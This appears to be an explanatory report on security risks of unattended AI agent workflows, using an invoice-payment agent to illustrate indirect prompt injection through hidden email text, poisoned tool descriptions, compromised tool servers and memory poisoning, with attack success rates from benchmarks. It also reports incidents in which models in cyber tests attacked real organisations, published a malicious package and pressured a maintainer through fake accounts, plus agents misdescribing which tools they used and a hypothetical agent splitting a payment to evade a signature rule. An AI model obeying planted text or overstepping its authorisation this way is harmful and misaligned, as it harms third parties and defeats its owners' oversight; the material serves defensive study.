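# Security risks of AI agent workflows that run without human approval

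## How an agent workflow runs, and what human approval does in it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop, together with the software that carries out those actions and returns the results. An agentic workflow is a multi-step task that one or more agents carry out. Often a schedule or an incoming message starts the workflow, rather than a person. A run is unattended when nobody approves or watches the steps as they happen.

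Running an agent unattended saves labour, but it also removes the person who might have caught a bad step before it took effect. Text planted in an email can redirect the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. An agent can also exceed its instructions without any attacker being involved. An attacker who cannot steal anything may still be able to keep the agent running until it uses up its money, time or permitted steps.

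### The parts of an agent

The model only reads and writes text, in units called tokens that are often shorter than a word. Providers usually bill by the token. The software around the model, called the host, does everything else. It keeps the history, carries out the calls and can enforce limits.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in its developer documentation. The host sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for the host to do something, such as run a search, execute code or send a message. The host carries out the calls, adds the results to the history, and runs the model again on the whole history. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool call. In Anthropic's example, a request to fix failing tests takes four passes. The first runs the tests,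 the second reads two files, the third edits one of them and reruns the tests, and the fourth reports the result. Larger jobs use dozens of tool calls in sequence.

A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. Instructions, tool descriptions, requests and results accumulate in the context from one step to the next. When it nears the model's limit, Anthropic's host replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the run. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the host inserts into every request. Memory can also outlast a run. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security nonprofit, distinguishes short-term memory within a session from long-term memory that later sessions can read.

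Some tools come with the host, and others run on separate servers that the host reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a kind of task. Tool descriptions and skill instructions both become part of the model's context, so whoever wrote them can influence what the model does next.

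### A payment workflow with a limit of 20 steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An email to the accounts mailbox starts a run at any hour. The agent can read the mailbox, query the order database and file payment requests, which the finance system pays in a nightly batch. Nobody monitors this process. The host stops any run after 20 steps, where a step is one call to the model plus any resulting tool calls.

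An ordinary run takes six steps. The model fetches the new email (step 1), opens the attached invoice (2), looks up the order number (3), checks the bank details on file for that supplier (4), files a payment request (5) and writes a one-line summary (6). The run ends there because the summary contains no tool call. The other fourteen steps allowed are for runs that need more work, such as when an order number is missing or one email contains five invoices.

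### Approving, watching and reviewing

People oversee agents to different degrees. In the strictest arrangement, a human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A looser one lets the agent proceed while somebody watches and can stop it. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for developers, covers runs that report events as they happen and that a developer can cancel partway. The watcher has to be quick, because a payment request goes through unless somebody intervenes.

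The loosest arrangement is for someone to read the trajectory, the full record of the run's steps, tool calls and results, after the run. In the payment workflow, a reviewer who does this before the nightly batch can still cancel a payment. By the next morning the money has gone, and the review can only help with the next case. The review also depends on a complete record, which is why OWASP recommends signed logs that nobody can alter. In an unattended run, nobody approves or watches the steps, but someone may still read the record afterwards.

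LangChain, which makes frameworks for building agents, describes how an approval step works. The model proposes a tool call. Before the host executes it, the software checks the call against the policy the developer has written for that tool. If the policy requires review, the host saves the state of the run and pauses. A person sees the tool's name and arguments, then approves the call, edits it or rejects it with a comment. The developer can make the pause depend on the arguments, so that a database lookup never pauses the run and a payment request does so only if the amount exceeds, say, 5,000 euros.

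The run continues after a rejection. The model receives the rejection as a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. LangChain's software can also run a tool that the reviewer rejected, because it checks the condition for review again when the run resumes and ignores the reviewer's answer if the condition no longer holds. For example, an invoice in dollars that needed review because it exceeded a threshold in euros could fall below that threshold if the exchange rate changed before the run resumed.

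Suppose a person must approve every payment request in the example, and one request has the right supplier and the right amount but a bank account in a country where that supplier has never traded. The approver knows things that aren't in the model's context, such as where the supplier banks and whether the firm ordered anything in August. The approver can therefore compare the request with what the company intended, while the model has only its context to go by. This check happens before the payment is made, which matters because a payment is hard to undo. It also slows the run. An agent that could file forty requests in ten minutes now files them only as fast as one person can read them, and the model makes no calls and costs nothing while it waits. The approver also has a chance to notice an oddity that no rule anticipated, such as six invoices from one supplier in a single morning.

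Software can do some of this without the person. Anthropic's host lets developers ban a tool outright or attach a hook, a small program that inspects a call before it runs and can refuse it. A hook that checked every payment against the bank details on file would have stopped the payment to the foreign account. Rate limits can restore some of the delay that approval caused, and CrewAI's *Agents*, the guide to another framework, lists an optional cap on requests per minute. But a hook catches only what its author thought of. No one compares the calls with unwritten intentions or notices that something is wrong, at least until someone reads the record.

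Human approval can also fail. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a case much like the payment workflow. An assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the assistant's memory has corrupted that verification, and a finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. The approval failed because the operator relied on the assistant's report, and checking the bank details independently might have prevented the payment. Approvers who face too many requests also stop reading them closely.

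### What stops a run when nobody is there

Unless something else stops it, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools. Anthropic tells developers that this is fine for well-defined tasks, but that vague ones, such as a request to improve a codebase, can run long. Frameworks therefore offer stopping rules that end the run when a count reaches a fixed limit.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
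|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | Turns, or dollars | None | Error, no final answer |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 in JavaScript | Error; in Python, optionally a fallback answer |
| LangGraph (LangChain) | Super-steps | 10,007 in Python, 25 in JavaScript | Error |
| CrewAI | Iterations | 20 | The agent must give its best answer |

Agent frameworks limit the length of a run in different units. OpenAI's Python reference page, *Runner*, defines a turn as one call to the model along with any tool calls that result. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default of ten turns and labels it a safety limit. LangGraph counts super-steps, which are ticks of its scheduler in which everything that can run in parallel runs together, and calls its cap the recursion limit. LangChain sets that limit at 10,007 in current Python versions, about 400 times the 25 it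 has kept in JavaScript.

Developers find this confusing too. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer named nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without hitting its limit of 50. A reply explained why, based on the source code. Each model call takes one super-step, and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many calls the round contains, so the run had used only about 35. At that rate, the JavaScript default allows 12 model calls and, if Python counts the same way, the Python default allows about 5,000. The payment workflow's 20 steps would use roughly 40 super-steps.

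A limit on turns or super-steps does not cap the number of tool calls inside each one. This matters for security because an agent limited to 20 steps could still file 30 payment requests in a single step. LangChain offers separate limits on model calls and tool calls, but a developer has to add them.

A cap on dollars comes closer to what the owner cares about, but spending can slightly exceed it. According to Anthropic, the excess can be the cost of one response, which the host can't calculate until the response arrives, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main one) spend before they stop. Timeouts limit running time, and CrewAI has an optional one for a whole task. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a timeout for a single tool call, which would catch a database query that hangs but miss a long series of quick queries.

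Reaching a limit does not undo what the agent has already done. If the payment agent hits step 20 with three of five invoices filed, those three requests stand, and under most of these frameworks the company gets an error message instead of a summary. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained of being unable to retrieve either the final output or the last tool result, although some of the work seemed complete. Retrying produced the same error. LangGraph users can recover partial results if they stream or save the state during the run. However, a retry in LangGraph reruns the affected part of the workflow from its beginning, and LangChain warns that any outside effects happen again too. For the payment agent, that could mean paying an invoice twice, unless the finance system rejects duplicates.

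CrewAI's rule has the opposite weakness. The run ends with an answer, so a program that checks only for errors will count a run that handled three of five invoices as a success. An error message, however, does not show why a run reached the limit. LangChain tells developers that reaching it unexpectedly probably means their own logic contains a cycle, though complex workflows may reach it naturally. An email designed to waste steps would produce the same message.

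### Attackers, trust boundaries and the OWASP list

A security analysis of agents can assume an attacker with little access. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes someone who can send ordinary inputs, such as documents, links, support tickets or requests, but cannot touch the code, the configuration or the trusted tools. Anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox fits that description. The paper also assumes that safeguards such as iteration limits and approval checks may be missing, or may not cover the part of the workflow that repeats.

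A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. In the payment workflow, it lies between the supplier's email and the agent's context. The boundary is weak because the email arrives as text among other text, and agents lack a firm separation between data and instructions, as OWASP points out. The agent can query the order database and file payments, which the supplier cannot do. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its greater rights on the outsider's behalf.

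They sort the resulting harm by what the victim loses. If the agent mails one supplier's prices to another, the company loses confidentiality. If it files a request for goods that nobody ordered, or swaps a bank account, the loss is one of integrity. If honest invoices go unpaid because the agent has used up its steps on other work, the company loses availability. An attack on availability only has to create work for the agent, so it needs no secret or forged bank account.

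Resource Overload is the fourth of 17 threats to agents in version 1.1 of OWASP's list, from December 2025. An attacker deliberately exhausts an agent's computing power, its memory or the outside services it depends on. Ordinary software faces such attacks too, but OWASP considers agents especially exposed because they schedule, queue and carry out tasks across sessions without direct human oversight, and can start further tasks and processes on their own. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker bombards an agent with requests that trigger calls to outside services until the agent uses up its quota, legitimate users can't get through and the owner has a large bill. The scenarios for this threat are hypothetical, so they illustrate how an attack could work but not how often such attacks happen.

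Overload also appears under other headings because OWASP organizes the list by the part of the system under attack. The entry on manipulating an agent's goals includes endless self-analysis, and two of the entries on multi-agent systems include floods of tasks.

In OWASP's tenth threat, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, an attacker overwhelms reviewers with requests, time pressure and complicated decisions until they approve in haste. In the payment workflow, reviewers might receive forty small requests late on a Friday, one of them fraudulent. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and having people review high-risk anomalies. That is sensible, but it leaves the automated steps without an approver, and OWASP thinks agents are prone to overload because they lack direct oversight. A company whose staff no longer approve small payments therefore needs another check on how many the agent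 can file.

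## How text from outside takes over an unattended agent

Anyone can email the accounts mailbox, and whatever they write becomes part of the model's context. An attacker who wants to steal the company's money can therefore start by sending an email.

### A hostile email in the payment workflow

Suppose the email appears to come from a real supplier and includes a plausible invoice. Below the signature, the sender has added a paragraph in white text on a white background, meant for whatever software processes the message. In it, the sender claims that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts department has confirmed the change, and tells the agent to use the new account instead of the one on file.

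In step 1 the agent fetches the email, and the host adds its full text to the history, including the white paragraph. Steps 2 and 3 go as usual because the attacker copied a genuine order number. In step 4 the agent looks up the supplier's bank details, and they don't match the invoice. Normally the agent might end the run here and ask a person, but the context now contains an explanation for the mismatch and an instruction about what to do. If the model follows the instruction, step 5 is a tool call that files a payment to the attacker's account. The host confirms that the agent is allowed to use this tool and sends the request with the company's own credentials. In step 6 the summary lists the invoice as processed with updated bank details. The run takes the usual six steps and produces no error, and the finance system pays that night.

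Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example of indirect prompt injection in which an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and the attack will work on any agent that summarizes the email and follows the instructions.

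A person approving step 5 would see the supplier, the amount and the account number, and would catch the fraud if they compared the account with the one on file. They would probably miss the white paragraph, and if they relied on the agent's explanation that the supplier had changed banks, they would be trusting a claim that came from the attacker. Fraudsters have long told human clerks the same story, so careful firms phone the supplier on a number they already have, which the payment agent can't do because it has no phone.

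### Why a model takes data for an instruction

Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. The standard fix is to send the command and the data separately. The database interprets the command first, so it can't run anything in the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The host marks where a tool result begins and ends, but those marks are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Training the model to give them weight makes it less likely to obey a tool result, but it still can. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) find the same weakness in many MCP implementations, where context, tool descriptions and executable instructions sit together without strong isolation. A later section on permissions covers some designs that keep untrusted text separate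 from the choice of actions.

A model can't ignore every instruction in outside text. An invoice can include instructions to quote a reference number or pay in two instalments, and the company wants the agent to follow them. So the model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested planted text on four agents that operate web browsers: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. The text posed as a system notice or a helpful tip that seemed to serve the user's goal, and it avoided blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions. Nine kinds of attack, including stealing passwords, switching on the user's camera and denial of service, succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The attacker could post comments or advertisements on pages the agent might visit but could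 not see the agent's reasoning or replies, and so had little information for adapting the attack. Agents were especially vulnerable when given vague tasks, such as summarizing a page, because they plan their own steps and can easily include an extra one.

Those agents date from 2025, and newer models resist prompt injection much better. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

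### The agent as a confused deputy

The attacker in the payment example doesn't have to break into any system. The payment tool and the finance system both work as designed. The agent is the confused deputy here, because the attacker uses the hostile email to exploit the agent's right to file payments.

The finance system can't catch this because it checks who sent the request, and the agent did send it. The request has no field that records the email text that prompted it. OWASP advises developers to check that whoever submits a request has the authority to make it. That works for a colleague who has logged in, but an email has no login, and nobody submits a request when a run starts on a schedule. OWASP also warns that the machine accounts and keys agents use may lack the session-based oversight that human logins get.

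What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can access. The camera attack in *Mind the Web* targeted agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, and it worked only if the user had already allowed a meeting site to use the camera. An agent in a remote browser with no stored passwords gives an attacker much less. Limits on individual tools help only partly, since an agent can combine tools in ways nobody planned. The payment agent might look up one supplier's prices, which it is allowed to do, and then quote them in a payment reference that another supplier will read.

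An attacker doesn't always need to plant text. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies in which researchers attacked agents to find weaknesses, describes agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and gave them unintended access. Researchers know much less about agents' harmful actions than about how hostile text gets in. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and classed 66% as work on attacks through an agent's inputs and only 4.7% as work on harmful actions such as misused tools.

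### Tool results, tool descriptions and compromised tools

The payment agent reads more than email. Every lookup in the order database returns text, and if suppliers can fill in delivery notes through a web portal, some of that text is theirs. An instruction in a delivery note works like one in an email, except that it comes from a system the company trusts. Instructions can also be in images, such as the screenshots and scanned documents that Hao and Tan (2026) used in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, where 38.7% of such attacks succeeded.

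An approver sees the final tool call, but the delivery note may have entered the context three steps earlier. Attackers can widen this gap on purpose. In *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a malicious task into separate tool calls and linked them to the user's real task with plausible steps in between. For example, an agent adding a calendar event gets a reason to search the mailbox, and the search then provides a reason to send an email. Someone approving these calls one at a time could find each one reasonable. Seeing the whole sequence next to the original request would give them a better chance of spotting the attack, since the user only wanted a calendar event.

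An attacker can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, which are in the context before the agent has read any email. The agent doesn't have to use the poisoned tool, because its description can change which other tool the model picks or what arguments it enters. The attacker might write, for example, that every payment confirmation must be copied to a certain address. Gaire and colleagues explain that such descriptions can lead to unauthorized actions even when the user approves each one. An attentive approver could notice the extra recipient in the call's arguments, but would probably not see the description that put it there, and might assume the address was part of company procedure.

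Compromised tools are even harder for an approver to catch. An attacker who controls the server behind a tool can make it do something other than what the call requested, or return text that steers the agent's next step. The approver sees only a call with the right supplier and the right amount, and has no reason to reject it. Gaire and colleagues describe operators who alter a tool after users have installed it, and others who register servers that imitate trusted ones. A person could have checked the publisher at installation, but approving each call later does little to reveal a change inside the tool.

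Skills raise a similar problem. A company installs a skill because it wants the agent to follow the instructions inside, so the model has little basis for treating them as suspect. Someone approving a resulting command could spot an unfamiliar web address in it. They would probably miss a harmful step inside a script that the skill calls by an ordinary name. (Some malicious tools leave the result correct and only inflate the bill, which a later section covers.)

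Hao and Tan tested attacks that arrive through tools in 2,579 runs on four models, with up to 648 runs per model. The workflows handled email, documents and cryptocurrency. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs and malicious servers in 34.5%. The success rate across these two kinds of attack and a third, which used images, was 31.9%. The attacks came from a fixed set of variants, so the attacker could not adapt. Hao and Tan judged success from the record of tool calls, because agents' own reports can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools they used. A manager who reviews unattended runs by reading the agent's summaries may therefore get a wrong account of which tools it used.

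### Poisoned memory

When an agent has long-term memory, an attack in one run can affect later runs. Suppose the payment agent keeps notes on suppliers. In March, a hostile email leads it to note that one supplier now prefers a different bank account. No payment takes place, and nothing looks wrong. When a genuine invoice arrives in June, the agent retrieves the note and sends the money to the attacker. Deleting the email after the agent had read it would not have prevented this, because the false information was already in the company's own records.

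Few companies would ask a person to approve the note in March, since saving a note involves no payment and looks harmless. A person who saw it could check the change with the supplier. The approver in June sees a payment that matches the notes on file. Unless the memory system records the source of each note, the approver has no record linking the payment to the email. The finance operator in Sotiropoulos's example, who relied on an assistant with a false memory, was in much the same position.

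Jiang and colleagues also tested this kind of attack. Their benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, and the attacker is a group of language models. One plans the attack, another writes and revises the hostile text, and a third judges the result. To poison the agent's memory, the attacker hides false preferences in emails, code comments or product descriptions, and the agent stores them as if they came from the user. When the agent later gets a request it would normally refuse, the stored preferences seem to justify it. The attacker can adapt for up to 5 turns when injecting a task and up to 12 when poisoning memory. The table compares these attacks with a single planted instruction that didn't change.

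| Model | Single planted instruction | Task injected over several turns | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.1 resisted nearly all the single-instruction attacks but followed about a fifth of those that took several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both kinds completely, but poisoned memory worked on it more than a third of the time, probably because a stored preference looks like something the user once said, so resistance to hostile documents doesn't help much. Slow persuasion shifted GPT-5.1 agents away from the user's objective in 73.7% of cases, for example by using product descriptions to nudge a shopping agent away from the cheapest option. Someone approving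 that purchase would see an ordinary product at a slightly higher price.

Simple defences helped unevenly. Repeating the user's request at every round cut the success rate of memory poisoning to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 27.0% for GPT-5.1. A classifier that scanned tool results for malicious instructions was less effective, with success rates of 32.7% and 38.5% respectively, probably because a false preference need not look like an instruction. Developers have since released newer versions of these models, so the rates are better evidence of how the attacks differ than of how today's agents would perform.

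### Success rates against models from 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic. When Claude Opus 4.8 came out, VentureBeat noted that other developers did not break their results down by the environment the agent works in. Most of the numbers below therefore concern Claude models and come from Anthropic's own tests or from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for Anthropic. They cover Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card of that model's successor, which came out in November.

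| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | No, fixed attacks | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding | Trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Trained longer on the same scenarios | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
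| Operating a screen | Trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | No, attacks written for an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

These rates were measured without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection. Gray Swan's benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. Fable 5.1 did far better on it than other companies' models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among those, with 9.2% of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts. For most of the others, between 24% and 53% succeeded.

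A low score on fixed attacks can go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, but the September system card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test setup changed so that an older Claude model answered some of the requests.

The coding tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves through trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers don't know the details of their target and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The point about detection is weaker for an unattended agent, because 200 strange emails might go unnoticed if nobody reads the accounts mailbox.

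Anthropic's safeguards include probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Against Shade, the stronger attacker, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. For a company that can lose a large payment to a single hijack, the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded matters more than the lower success rate.

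In the coding tests, a separate filter for cybersecurity risks sent many of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks by the stronger version of Shade were against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and followed the attacker's instructions in none of them. A developer who chooses a model for its resistance to injection should therefore find out which model will answer the requests.

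Results also vary greatly with the environment. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better when operating a screen than when coding, though the tests had also changed.

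In the browser test, no attack succeeded once Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls. However, the attackers had written those attacks for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for the newer model or its safeguards.

### How small chances add up

An agent that runs every day gives attackers many opportunities. Suppose each outside item it reads has a 1% chance of hijacking it, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 items hijacks the agent is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For 500 items, it is over 99%.

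The 1% is the chance that an item is hostile and also succeeds. Most email is harmless, so the true figure for the payment agent is probably much lower. If one email in 10,000 is hostile and a tenth of those succeed, the chance is one in 100,000 per email. The agent would then need to read about 69,000 emails before the chance of a hijack reached 50%. At 100 emails per working day, that would take nearly three years.

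Real attempts are not independent, however. In Gray Swan's tests, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict success for 38% of attackers within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The results of the Fable 5.1 coding test depart from the formula even more. At 9.26% per attempt, a scenario would have about a four-in-a-billion chance of surviving 200 independent attempts, yet nine of the 40 survived.

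This happens because the successful attacks are concentrated in the easier scenarios. In an extreme case, one agent out of 100 falls for every attack and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one agent at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An email that has failed 99 times against the same agent will most likely fail again.

That is less reassuring for a company with many similar agents. If each item has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent, 100 items produce one hijack on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the hijacks come in clusters when they are not. An email that works on one payment agent will probably work on others with the same model and instructions, and may keep working until someone notices.

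The formula is also wrong, in the opposite direction, when an attacker learns from failure. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose to about 80% as the number of turns allowed to the attacker increased to five. Such an attacker needs feedback, but the payment agent doesn't reply to suppliers, so the attacker learns mainly whether the money arrived. A clerk reading the mailbox might block the sender after the third odd invoice, but in an unattended workflow the attacker can keep sending new versions until one works or a filter stops them.

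## How an agent causes harm with no attacker present

An agent can also cause harm when none of the emails it reads contain hostile instructions. It oversteps when, while working on the task its owner set, it takes a step the owner never authorized. This differs from hijacking, in which the agent follows someone else's instructions. Because an overstep involves no planted text, a filter for hostile instructions won't prevent it, and an investigator won't find such text in the record afterward.

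Overstepping requires a goal, access broad enough to do harm, and nobody to refuse the step. The loop makes it more likely, because the model usually tries something else when a tool call fails. An agent that can't finish its task by permitted means may therefore move on to means that nobody permitted, and its credentials determine how far it gets. (An agent that keeps repeating the same failed step mostly wastes money, as a later section on loops explains.)

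### Three ways to overstep

Suppose the company tells its payment agent to clear all open invoices by the end of the month. The agent might misread the instruction by taking "all" to include three invoices that a clerk is disputing with the supplier.

The agent might instead have wrong information about its environment. For example, if its instructions describe the finance system as a test copy, it may file a few made-up invoices to check whether the payment tool works. If the tool is connected to the live system, the company will pay those invoices.

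An agent might also know about a boundary and cross it anyway. For example, a company might require a second signature on payments above 5,000 euros. An agent with an invoice for 8,000 euros and nobody available to sign might file two payments of 4,000 euros instead.

Clearer wording would have protected the disputed invoices, and a properly separated test system would have made the invented ones harmless. Neither change would have prevented the split payment, because the agent already had the rule. To prevent that, the company would need a check outside the model, such as a finance system that adds up payments for the same invoice. Real incidents often mix these causes, and the evidence about what information a model had comes largely from its written reasoning, which can be incomplete.

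### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It published the report on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion by its own models. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and disclosed it on September 9.

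Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had turned off the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, as is usual in such tests, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

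In four runs of an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials, gained access to several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records. According to Anthropic, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

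Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. It then published a malicious package, meant for the fictional company to install, on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the run getting a PyPI account, which included trying to find money for a phone number. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

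An internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It had checked whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica. It later corrected that conclusion and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually kept attacking, so the company may have been lucky that it stopped the first time.

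In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to give an agent a way to stop and report that it has failed.

None of these victims reported the intrusions. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed them, and Anthropic found the January case only seven months later.

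### Whether a wrong belief explains the Mythos 5 attack

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to think everything they reached was simulated. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

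Anthropic abandoned that reading in September after further experiments. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it was pursuing a plan.

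Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, but with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. If the wrong belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have made the attack rarer. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in a way that favours continuing.

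One form of evidence did work, a line Anthropic added stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. With that line, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Reminders about scope also worked, but less well once the model had taken more turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed, and never without a reminder.

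This is a problem for unattended runs that rely on written rules. A rule given at the start may be hundreds of tool calls old by the time it matters, while an instruction from a person who steps in at that moment would be the newest part of the model's context.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a capture-the-flag exercise that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended scope, but the agents also overstepped in some runs with a correct prompt.

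AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI had no approval step of its own. The attack failed because the project required the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer refused.

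The institute found no real-world harm from the activity. It learned of the activity on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorized actions had begun on July 25.

To find out why the model did this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted it from just before it submitted the malicious code. They used the host's usual process to summarize the history up to that point, then edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued working for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the tool results so that nobody could be hurt.

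Edits telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 of them, it continued the attack in every sample. After about four edits, when asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That looks inconsistent with Anthropic's result, where one plain line was enough to stop the model from publishing its package. However, the two teams replayed different incidents. Anthropic's line was also in the latest tool result, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work, and this difference in placement may explain some of the gap. If so, a warning kept in the summary of a long run may still have less effect than one the model has just received.

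### Other models in the same position

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hard security task and a history of failed attempts. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
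| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

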